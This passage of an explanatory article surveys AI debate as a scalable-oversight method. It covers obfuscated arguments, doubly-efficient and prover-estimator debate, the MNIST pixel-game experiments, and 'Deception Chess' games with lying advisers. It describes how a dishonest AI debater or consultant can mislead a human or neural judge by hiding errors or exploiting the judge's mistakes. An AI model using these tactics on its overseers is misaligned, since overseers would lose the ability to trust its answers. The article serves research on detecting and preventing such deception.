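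They found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a long chain of steps, at least one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find the error. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can quickly prove that such a number is composite, meaning that smaller numbers multiply together to make it, without finding those smaller numbers. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and offers two supporting statements:

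- It has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but identifying it would require finding a factor, and no efficient method for that is known. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, so the judge sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains an error but cannot say where.

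Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that an error in the honest proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so the failure to find an error counts in the proof's favour. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. To build an argument of that kind, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that the claim implies the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

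Judges cannot solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones are long too. The researchers started writing out two honest physics arguments, and each had about thirty claims before it was half finished. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks a hundred at random will miss the error 90% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to search in full or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. In complexity terms, this shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. This excludes much of what experts know. For example, a physicist may be 90% sure of an answer because of long experience with similar problems, but be unable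 to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

### Reply 1: write out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by removing the hidden parts of the argument. Their basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, in enough detail for a person to check it.
2. Bob reads it and points to one step that he says is wrong.
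3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. An honest Bob can find any mistake by going through the text, which takes about as much effort as writing it. This works even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The judge does the same amount of work however long the argument is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates a 75% chance that a person would agree about the flaw. When Bob objects to this step, the researchers ask a group of people about the flaw, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. Nobody has to check the rest of the review.

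Because people's verdicts vary, small errors in Alice's estimates could add up over thousands of steps. The guarantee therefore works best when small changes in individual judgements barely affect the final answer. If K measures how sensitive the answer is to these changes, the number of human judgements needed grows with K².

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, shows how little of a debate the judge has to read. In its example, a calculation is made up of simple yes-or-no operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob gives the position of a mistake. For a calculation with about a million operations, Bob's message is 20 bits long, and the judge then reads the disputed result and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it covers the judge's reading time but not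 obfuscation.

In doubly-efficient debate, the extra work falls to Alice. In a code review, for example, the programmer would have to document how and why every line works before the review began. The method may also not work for some questions that a capable model could answer quickly, because any version of the answer that a person could check would be too long to write. The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the questions.

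### Reply 2: ask the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate tries to keep the argument short without requiring Bob to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for whether the smaller claims are true.
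3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that claim, which Alice breaks down in turn.
5. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. Alice earns a reward proportional to the difference, but only if she correctly predicted its direction.

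Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten claims, one of which is wrong, and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that the argument fails while giving each claim a 10% chance of being the false one. If Alice challenges one of these estimates, the claim is probably true, so Bob was only 10 percentage points off. If she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the gap shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an error she cannot locate, whereas in the older protocols the same uncertainty would have won her the debate.

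But a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice, spreading small doubts over a correct argument until the whole seems unlikely. The protocol can protect her only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε.

A majority vote is fairly stable. If eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, at least two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Doubts spread evenly over the eight could do this only if each study had at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In a chain of twelve steps that must all be correct, doubts of about 8% per step could overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 12.

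Stability forces a dishonest Bob to make an error large enough for Alice to exploit. Suppose Alice is right, but Bob gives her conclusion only a 20% chance. With ρ = 4, his 80% doubt requires at least 20% doubt about one of the supporting claims, and Alice can challenge that estimate. At the next level, he needs at least 5% doubt to stay consistent. The available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round to compensate for these shrinking errors. If ρ were 1,000, Bob could support his 80% doubt with errors of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

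The protocol guarantees that an honest Alice can earn a reward against any Bob if she has a stable argument made of claims she can answer. It also guarantees that an honest Bob can hold down the average reward of a dishonest Alice, even when her argument is unstable, with only moderately more computing power than she has. When stability fails, the protocol therefore tends to reject correct arguments rather than accept false ones. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three new co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new proof.

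Several gaps remain. Many mathematical proofs are unstable, because one false step ruins them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical parts and using debate only for looser evidence. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. Bob's workload rises exponentially with the number of claims per round, so that number has to stay small.

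Training may be the hardest part. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists by describing a procedure that would produce it, but nobody can run this procedure because it requires the right answers. Ordinary training would have to find the strategy some other way. It might also need many debates to get a useful signal, roughly ρ raised to the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ = 4 and about 250,000 if ρ = 12.

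### Does the judge need two debaters?

According to a well-known theorem in computer science, a single untrusted expert can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true answer in PSPACE, as long as the problem is stated entirely in mathematics and the checker asks the right questions. The proof fails when the answer depends on human judgement, because the checker can ask a person for a verdict but cannot analyse how the person reached it. Adding a second debater restores the result for these problems.

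Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this remedy needs two models of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. They show that one expert is enough if the answer is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change. In a simplified version, the expert commits to all the judgements the argument uses, and the checker then tests a random sample. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 1% of the judgements are wrong, 300 checks will find a wrong judgement behind a false conclusion about 95% of the time.

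The single-expert method and prover-estimator debate therefore work best on arguments that still hold despite a few errors. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-expert method can work efficiently for every argument. If the conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to look at all of them.

### How debate relates to recursive reward modelling

Debate and recursive reward modelling have a common origin. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving recalls that debate began as a variant of Christiano's scheme for splitting hard questions into easier ones. Christiano later placed recursive reward modelling in the same family.

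In both methods, a second system can criticise an agent's plan before the judge decides. In recursive reward modelling, the critic has already been trained on an easier task, but for something like a climate plan there may be no such task. Debate needs no easier task because the critic learns at the same time as the agent, and wins only when the agent loses. But the critic has to keep up with the agent, because a debater that becomes more capable than its opponent can tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

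In recursive reward modelling, several assistants can report on different aspects of a novel and leave the judge to weigh their reports, whereas a debate follows a single dispute to its end. Irving and colleagues propose that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. They are confident that this works when the pieces of evidence add up, as in the prime-counting game, but less sure when people combine evidence in more complicated ways.

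Obfuscated arguments are a problem for both debate and recursive reward modelling. Barnes and Christiano expect them to limit debate and Christiano's question-splitting scheme, and an assistant in recursive reward modelling could face the same difficulty if an agent submits a plan with a flaw that nobody can locate. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and debate relies on a lie being easier to refute than to tell. Both assumptions fail for an obfuscated argument, because it is easy to write and very hard to fault.

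## The pixel game: a judge who sees a few dots of an image

The debate theorem assumes perfect players and a judge that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues included a small experiment in their 2018 paper to test how well honest debaters do when the judge makes many mistakes. Language models were too weak at the time to debate in words, so the debaters revealed parts of a picture instead. The picture stands for everything a strong agent knows, and each revealed pixel stands for one statement in an argument.

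### The 2018 experiment

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The judge was a neural network trained to guess the digit from only six random pixels per image, all taken from the pen strokes. On new images it guessed correctly 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels per image, reached 48.2%. Random guessing would score about 10%.

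The researchers then froze the judge, meaning that they stopped its training, and had two computer players compete in front of it:

1. Both players see the whole image. The honest player names the true digit, and the liar names a wrong one.
2. The players take turns revealing one pixel from the pen strokes. They can choose misleading pixels but cannot alter them.
3. After six pixels, or four in the shorter game, the judge compares its scores for the two named digits and ignores the other eight. The player whose digit scores higher wins.

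The players were untrained and chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game and focuses on those that have gone well so far. Before every move, the program ran 10,000 trial continuations and got the judge's verdict at the end of each. It then played the pixel it had tried most often. Because the search used the real judge's verdicts on the actual test images, the players made none of the mistakes that a trained agent makes on unfamiliar images.

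For each image, the researchers ran a game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of the nine succeeded. The search is partly random, so taking the liar's best result out of nine rewards luck as well as skill. To reduce the role of luck, they averaged three games for each lie. The table gives the share of images on which the honest player won.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Liar names no digit in advance | Liar commits to a digit |
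|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With commitment, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The comparison with 59.4% is reasonable even though the judge originally chose among ten digits and each debate offered only two, because the honest player had to beat all nine lies. If all nine games used the same random pixels, the true digit would win every one only when it was already the judge's top guess.

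Irving and colleagues suggest the gain arises because an image usually contains more pixels that point convincingly to the truth than to a lie. In one of their games, the image shows a 5, and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest player answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

Both players did better when they moved second. Another group later rebuilt the game and found that this advantage was large when the players searched only a little, and mostly disappeared when they searched more. The same group used debates to train a new network to recognise whole digits without access to the true labels. The network guessed a digit, a debate tested the guess, and the network learned from the guess only if the guess won. The network became more accurate than the debates that had trained it,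 probably because some of the debates' errors cancelled out.

### Why the liar has to commit

In the version without commitment, the judge considers all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. The liar can therefore switch to a different wrong digit during the game, which a liar committed to one digit cannot do. Suppose the true digit is a 4, and the liar starts with pixels that fit either a 9 or a 6. If the honest player uses a pixel to rule out the 9, the liar can steer the judge towards the 6, and the honest player may run out of pixels before ruling that out too.

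The effect was largest in the shortest games. In the four-pixel game, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of the time against a liar who had not committed to an answer, barely above the judge's accuracy with random pixels. When the liar had to commit, the honest player won 83.8% of the time. The ban on changing answers in the holiday debate serves the same purpose.

Some lies worked well even with commitment. Most successful ones claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, as was a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of allowing players to reveal only pixels from the pen strokes. The best proof that a digit isn't an 8 would be a background pixel where an 8 has ink, but the honest player could not reveal one. A debate's rules can therefore favour certain lies by excluding the evidence against them.

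The researchers also built a website where people could play a version with words. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, but they rarely need to. If one falsely says a spot is green, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so leaving the claim unchallenged amounts to conceding that it is true. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win because the liar had to invent details that fitted the rest of the picture. Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to give the liar a fair chance.

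### What the comparison with random pixels left open

The MNIST experiment compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels. It had no consultancy condition, in which a single agent chooses all the pixels. A single agent might also have chosen more useful pixels than random selection did, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from having an opponent.

The judge had learned from random pixels and was then frozen, so it treated the pixels it saw in the game as random, although both players had chosen them to influence it. A judge familiar with the game might have drawn different conclusions from the same pixels. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because training it during the game would have required the true label of every image. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody has, so they considered such training a particularly bad test.

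Ruzak's *my personal research agenda version 1* (2026) supplied the missing comparison for MNIST. Ruzak divided each image into 36 square cells and let a frozen judge see four of them. The judge was 59.3% accurate when the cells were chosen at random. In another test, a consultant chose all four cells and the answer it wanted the judge to accept. It named the right digit for 89.8% of the images. In debates of two and four turns, the first agent named the right digit for 94.8% and 95.0%. Ruzak took this lead of about five points as support for debate. A larger repeat later in 2026 added two checks that cast doubt on this interpretation.

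### The 2026 repeat

The repeat kept the grid of 36 cells and the limit of four, which allows 58,905 different selections of cells for each image. It used three collections of images, each with ten classes: MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each collection by removing simple statistical differences between the classes, such as average brightness at each point. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values scores 10% on the whitened images, no better than chance, so a judge has to recognise more complex patterns.

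The judge was again a small neural network. With the best possible four cells, it could do almost as well as a network that saw the whole picture. On whitened CIFAR-10, for example, its accuracy was 31.0% with random cells and 67.4% with ideal cells, compared with 69.6% for the network that saw the whole picture. Four cells were therefore enough for the judge if an agent chose them well and honestly.

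In the consultancy condition, one agent names a class and reveals all four cells. Unlike in standard consultancy, the agent can name any class, and it picks the combination of class and cells that the judge will score highest. This makes the condition closer to ordinary reward modelling.

In the debate condition, the first agent names a class and an opponent tries to lower the judge's confidence in it. Either the first agent reveals two cells and then the opponent reveals two, or they alternate one cell at a time over four turns. Both agents use minimax, choosing each move on the assumption that the other player will make the most damaging reply. Against frozen judges, they search every possible game.

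Besides judge accuracy, the researchers measured selection accuracy, which is how often the first agent names the true class. In four-turn debates over whitened MNIST, the first agent named the right digit 93.3% of the time, while the judge, which saw only the cells, guessed it 75.8% of the time. The researchers consider selection accuracy more important because the debate is needed only in training.

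### How a consultant exploits a frozen judge

An invented example with four cells, W, X, Y and Z, shows how the protocols can lead to different answers. The picture is a 7. The judge sees two of the cells and has to decide whether it is a 7 or a 1.

| Cells shown | Judge's probability for 7 | Judge's probability for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| W and X | 80% | 20% |
| W and Y | 75% | 25% |
| X and Y | 75% | 25% |
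| W and Z | 70% | 30% |
| X and Z | 65% | 35% |
| Y and Z | 5% | 95% |

The judge gives the right answer for five of the six pairs. But a consultant looks for the highest number in the table, 95% for a 1, so it claims the picture is a 1 and shows Y and Z. The better a consultant is at searching, the more reliably it finds such rare mistakes. For a real image in the repeat, it can search 58,905 selections of cells for each of ten classes.

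In a debate, the first agent shows one cell and the opponent shows the other. If the agent claims a 1 and shows Z, the opponent shows W, and the judge gives the claim 30%. If the agent claims a 7 and shows W, the opponent's best reply is Z, which leaves the claim at 70%. The agent therefore does better by claiming a 7, which is the truth. The opponent prevents the agent from showing Y and Z together, without arguing for the 7.

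Averaging the judge's probabilities over all six pairs would also have given the right answer, without any opponent. The mean probability for a 7 is about 62%, because the one bad pair counts for only a sixth of the total. Ruzak's earlier comparison did not include this baseline.

### Quantilisers: a dial for optimisation

To test how the protocols behave as agents get stronger, the researchers adjusted the agents' strength gradually using quantilisers. Jessica Taylor proposed these at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to agents that always pick the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. If its goal doesn't mention market crashes, the most profitable plan may cause one.

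A quantiliser starts from a set of actions considered reasonably safe, such as those a person might take, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, weighted by its original probability. With q = 1 it behaves like the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

This limits the possible harm, because keeping only a fraction q of the original probability makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose one in a thousand of a person's actions would be disastrous. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 will choose a disastrous action at most one time in a hundred, even if all the disastrous actions have high scores. With q = 0.001 there is no useful guarantee, since every action in the top thousandth could be disastrous.

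In the pixel game, the safe starting point is a random selection of cells. For each class, a quantilised consultant takes the k selections that most favour that class and averages the judge's confidence in the class over them. It names the class with the highest average and shows the judge one of that class's k selections at random. In the invented example, a consultant with k = 1 claims the image is a 1. With k = 3, the average is about 77% for a 7 and 53% for a 1, so the consultant correctly answers 7. When k equals the number of possible selections, the consultant averages the judge's confidence over all of them.

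In debate, each player ranks its moves by how well the rest of the game is likely to go and picks at random from the best k. The researchers did not randomise the choice of class, because this would have mixed random labels into the answers and pushed weak agents towards 10% accuracy.

These agents are not realistic models of weak players. Their moves are partly random, but each agent calculates exactly how the others will randomise theirs. The dial also measures only how selectively an agent chooses evidence, and all the agents see the whole picture.

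### Results against a frozen judge

The table compares the selection accuracy of the weakest possible agent, which averages the judge's outputs over all 58,905 selections, with that of full-strength agents. The column for one random selection shows the judge's own accuracy.

| Pictures | One random selection | Average over all selections | Full-strength consultancy | Full-strength four-turn debate |
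|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Consultancy got worse as the consultant got stronger. Between the weakest and strongest consultants, selection accuracy fell by 3.1 points on MNIST and by as much as 22.8 points on whitened MNIST. With debate, accuracy stayed nearly flat and ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the average over all selections. At full strength, debate beat consultancy on all six image sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

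This large lead mostly disappears when debate is compared with an average of the judge's predictions over different selections of cells. Averaging raises accuracy on MNIST from 60.6% to 93.5%, because errors from different selections tend to cancel out. The judge could not do this alone, since it would have to see the whole image in pieces, but an agent could do it without an opponent or any skill in choosing evidence. Even at the best setting, where both players chose from the same number of moves, debate beat this average by only 2.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 points on MNIST and less than one point on the other four datasets.

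The researchers conclude that the opponent acts mainly as a regulariser, which stops an agent from fitting its behaviour too closely to the judge's flaws. A consultant controls all four cells, so it can assemble exactly the combination that the judge misreads. In debate, an agent controls only two, and the opponent can use the other two to spoil the combination. Protecting against this failure made a difference of more than 20 points on two sets of pictures. But this benefit is more modest than the one in the theorem, where debate lets the judge settle questions that a single agent could not help it settle.

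On five of the six sets of pictures, judge accuracy rose as the consultant got stronger, peaked 78–95% of the way to full strength, and then fell. A moderately strong consultant shows the judge clearer evidence than randomly chosen pixels would, but a very strong one exploits the judge's mistakes. On MNIST, the remaining set, judge accuracy kept rising up to full strength, even though the consultant was choosing the right class less often.

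When the two debaters differed in strength, a stronger opponent usually made the first agent's choice of class slightly more accurate but made the judge less accurate. The opponent reveals half of the cells in a debate and tries to lower the judge's confidence, so the judge sees less helpful evidence than it would from a consultant. The researchers suggest a future test in which the first agent reveals three cells and the opponent reveals one.

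### Training the judge

The theorem assumes a judge that has limited computing power but makes the best use of it, and that understands how the debaters choose their evidence. A judge trained on random cells meets neither condition. If debate helps only such a judge, the reason may be that the judge is easy to fool. The researchers therefore trained new judges on the games they would have to decide:

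1. The agents search for their best play against the current judge.
2. The judge sees the cells from that play and gives a probability for each of the ten classes.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the true label and adjusts the judge slightly.
4. The agents search again, now against the adjusted judge.

The agents don't learn, because they search afresh each time. Only the judge changes, so training avoids the common problem of two learners continually reacting to each other without settling down. The researchers reported no instability.

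Irving and colleagues had pointed out that a real overseer could not train a judge this way for questions without known answers. The researchers who repeated the experiment accepted that the procedure doesn't simulate realistic oversight. They used true labels to test whether debate still has an advantage once the judge is as good as its small network allows.

Searching every possible game at each training step would have taken too long, so the agents examined a sample. The judge could score up to 1,296 selections per image under each protocol, so neither protocol had an advantage from searching more. The consultant tried 1,296 random sets of cells. In two-turn debates, each player considered 36 pairs of cells, giving 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations. In four-turn debates, the players considered six cells on each turn, giving 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296.

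### Three rules for the opponent

The researchers trained separate judges under three rules, which differ in what the opponent has to claim.

Under the asymmetric rule, the opponent names no class and only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first agent's claim. The opponent loses nothing by criticizing, so the judge may come to doubt correct claims.

Under the symmetric rule, the opponent must name a class right after hearing the first agent's. The first agent's score is the judge's probability for its own class minus the probability for the opponent's class. The opponent can no longer attack a claim without defending one of its own, but it may name the same class as the first agent. The score is then always zero, so neither player has any reason to show informative cells.

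Under the third rule, the opponent chooses its class only after all four cells are visible. It still has to defend an answer, but it cannot fix the score at zero in advance. The first agent has a reason to show cells that make its class win, and the opponent has a reason to show cells that might put another class ahead.

The table gives results for two-turn debates. In the first two columns of figures, the judge saw only the cells, as in 2018. In the last two, it also saw which classes the agents had named.

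| Protocol | MNIST, claims hidden: judge accuracy | MNIST, claims hidden: selection accuracy | MNIST, claims shown: selection accuracy | Whitened FashionMNIST, claims shown: selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | Not reported | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, asymmetric | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| Debate, symmetric | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 76.2% |
| Debate, opponent names a class last | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 75.5% |

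No version of debate meaningfully beat consultancy. Debate's largest lead in the table is 0.8 points, for the symmetric rule on whitened FashionMNIST. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, two-turn debate led by about one point, which the researchers estimated was not statistically significant. The results differ most from those with the frozen judge on whitened FashionMNIST, where full-strength consultancy had scored 50.6% and debate had scored almost 23 points higher. Part of that change could come from the consultant's smaller search, which now covered only 2.2% of the possible selections.

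The problem with the symmetric rule is clear when the judge cannot see the claims. Judge accuracy fell to 58.4%, slightly below the frozen judge's score on random cells, while the first agent still named the right digit 93.8% of the time. The agents often agreed on the answer and then showed the judge cells that contained almost no information about the digit.

The researchers advise against simply forbidding the debaters from giving the same answer, because in realistic tasks it is hard to tell whether two long answers are really different. They recommend the third rule instead and suggest trying it with language models.

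On MNIST with claims shown, selection accuracy fell from about 94% with two turns to between 88% and 89% with four, even though extra turns should help according to the analogy with complexity theory. The researchers found no clear explanation. Debates with exact search against a frozen judge showed no such drop, so sampling only a few moves may have caused it, but the exact-search debates also used a different judge.

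### What the trained judges learned

The judge sees which class the first agent claims the image belongs to. The agent sees the whole image and could name the right class, but it names whichever class the judge will score highest. If the judge believed every claim, all ten classes would score equally well, and the agent would have no reason to choose the true one. Training penalises the judge for believing false claims, so it learns to give low scores to claims that the visible cells contradict, though false claims that four cells cannot disprove can still succeed.

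The trained judges nearly always adopted the first agent's claim, and judge accuracy matched selection accuracy almost exactly. The judges were right to do so, because their low scores for detectable lies had already pushed the agent towards the truth. Someone who saw only the verdicts might miss this effect.

The researchers also tested whether the judges used the structure of a debate. They trained control judges that saw the same kind of evidence but could not tell which player had revealed which cell. With claims hidden and the asymmetric rule, removing this information reduced judge accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% in two-turn debates and from 85.2% to 73.7% in four-turn debates. With claims shown, there was almost no difference. The judges may therefore have used the information mainly to work out which digit the first agent was defending, not to weigh an argument against its rebuttal.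 The comparison is imperfect because the judges that saw the claims also had a different network design.

The method failed when the researchers trained the judge to answer only whether the first agent's claim was correct. In ten of thirteen versions, selection accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, and the best version reached 20.4%. The judge's training error still kept falling. A judge given mostly false claims can be right most of the time by rejecting them, which gives the agent no incentive to find the true class. The researchers therefore advise training the judge to give a probability for every possible answer, but they don't know how to extend this to open-ended questions, which have no short list of answers.

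### Adding symbols to the evidence

A debater using words can present evidence and explain what it means, but revealing a cell only presents evidence. To test a minimal form of argument, the researchers let the agents attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell they revealed. The symbols had no meaning at first, but the judge could learn to interpret them during training. If the symbols had improved accuracy, the agents would have been doing some of the work of interpreting the image for the judge.

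The symbols made almost no difference to judge accuracy. The researchers compared judges with and without them for consultancy and both lengths of debate, on whitened FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and the effect ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.3. The agents used the symbols and the judges responded to them, but the symbols seemed mostly to repeat the class that the first agent had already named. The researchers could not rule out that the training had failed to find a better use for them.

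### Limits of the pixel game

The weak result for debate depends partly on the use of images. Four random cells usually reveal something about what an image shows, so averaging over many random selections is a strong alternative to debate. Random evidence is much less useful in other tasks. For example, a few random lines from a novel will rarely answer a question about its plot, and averaging over many samples could even favour a wrong answer. Having an opponent might help more in such tasks.

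Small judges may also be unable to benefit from debate. The researchers think larger networks judging more complex images might make better use of the agents' exchange. They also suggest that debate may help more when the judge lacks reasoning ability than when it lacks information. A judge with unlimited reasoning power that sees only four cells could work out every relevant argument alone, so it would need only the evidence. Agents that reason on the judge's behalf would be more useful to one that sees everything but reasons poorly.

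They also advise experimenters to check, before comparing debate with consultancy, that the chosen task lets the consultant gain by misleading the judge. If honesty already earns the consultant the highest reward, the comparison provides little evidence about whether an opponent makes agents more honest.

The agents in both the 2018 game and the repeat found their moves by search. Debaters that argue in words would have to learn instead, because no program can search through every possible argument. But two agents that learn by playing each other may never settle on a good strategy. Ruzak studied this problem with small neural networks playing noughts and crosses. Training both players at once against each other's latest version was unstable and gave the worst results. The best method drew four opponents at random from the saved versions, including the current one, and trained each player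 against whichever of the four did best. This would be expensive for large language models, because it requires storing many copies of each one.

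## Chess with lying advisers

The judge in the pixel game lacked information, whereas a beginner at chess can see the whole board but has less skill than an expert. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, suggested using this difference in skill to test whether people could get AI systems they couldn't trust to solve AI alignment. A weak chess player would receive advice from three experts, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. If the player still did better than usual, people might also be able to get useful work out of AI systems that sometimes lie.

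Zane, a LessWrong user, turned the suggestion into a game with three roles:

- Player A is weak and chooses every move for one side.
- Player B is stronger than A and plays the other side.
- Three advisers, stronger than both players, discuss the moves with A. One wants A to win, and the other two only pretend to.

Player A is the judge and evaluates the advice when choosing each move. The two measures of success are whether A wins and whether A can tell afterwards which adviser was honest.

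### Game 1: a win and a wrong guess

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reported the first game on 3 November. Alex played against Komodo 12, a chess program playing at limited strength. Zane was the honest adviser, and two other users, Aphyer and Adam, were the liars. They discussed the moves in an online chat, and the whole game had a three-hour limit.

Zane roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800–900, Komodo's at 1200–1300 and the advisers' at 1500–1600. At the midpoints of these ranges, the Elo formula gives Alex an expected score of about 0.09 points per game against Komodo without help, and gives a player as strong as the advisers about 0.85.

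The liars gave good advice at first so that they wouldn't expose themselves. On move 17, Adam suggested a pawn advance that turned out to be Alex's first big mistake, and nobody objected much. Zane had considered two replies to it but missed the one Komodo played.

On move 21, Zane and Adam both favoured an active queen move. Aphyer also thought it was best, and so argued against it, warning that the queen might get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex chose a quieter move. A chess engine later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so Aphyer's invented warning had saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder.

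Komodo then made several simple mistakes, including giving away a pawn. On move 30, Zane recommended a sacrifice that led to a simpler winning position, but Alex found it too suspicious, played something else and still won. When asked which adviser was honest, Alex gave a 70% probability that it was Aphyer.

The win is some evidence that the advice helped, since Alex would probably have lost alone. It is weaker evidence that Alex could tell good advice from bad, because the liars had given mostly good advice in the first half. Aphyer had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, and thought this would probably have worked if the game against Komodo had lasted another fifteen moves.

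Alex focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and treated unanimous advice as a strong signal. This is sensible when exactly one adviser is honest, because unanimous advice must include the honest adviser's. But it can't correct that adviser's mistakes, as the pawn advance showed. Alex also found it much easier to evaluate the suggested moves than to think of good ones, which fits the assumption behind reward modelling, at least for a gap of this size.

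Zane, the honest adviser, wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to hold back moves that were right but looked suspicious. A reader suggested naming the best move, admitting that it looked suspicious and offering a safer alternative. Adam, who was lying, recommended a bad king move that everyone else rejected, and then felt unable to back down because an honest adviser would not give way to people who were probably lying.

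### Game 2: a capture that lost the queen

The second game had a wider skill gap. The player, Max Thibodeaux, was new to chess. The opponent, Komodo 10, had an official rating of 1400, which Zane considered somewhat inflated. The advisers, rated roughly 1900 on the same website, were Conor Bekaert, who was honest, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine, who were lying.

Max had trouble with chess notation from the start. On move 15, the advisers suggested one pawn move and Max played another by mistake. The game was still undecided on move 22, when Max's knight could capture a rook. Blake recommended the capture, and Conor insisted it was a horrible blunder. With time running short, Max took the rook at once, and White's queen then captured Max's queen. By the usual piece values, Max had gained 5 points and lost 9. White checkmated Max twelve moves later.

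| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, about 800–900 | Max, a beginner |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, about 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 |
| Advisers | About 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Time limit | 3 hours, about 2½ used | 3 hours, just over 2 used |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Player's guess afterwards | 70% that a liar was honest | Named both liars |

Max said afterwards that Blake was clearly lying, but had not realised that there were supposed to be two liars. When told, Max correctly named Henri as the other, with 90% confidence. So Alex won while trusting the wrong adviser, and Max lost after following an adviser Max later identified as a liar. A player can succeed at finding a good move but fail at finding the liar, or the reverse.

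Zane thought the liars' advantage grew much larger as the gap widened. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general strategic ideas. Conor found it hard to make honest advice of this kind sound better than the alternatives. One reader took this as a reason to doubt debate as a safety method, because both sides can appeal to general principles when the right answer depends on details the judge cannot follow.

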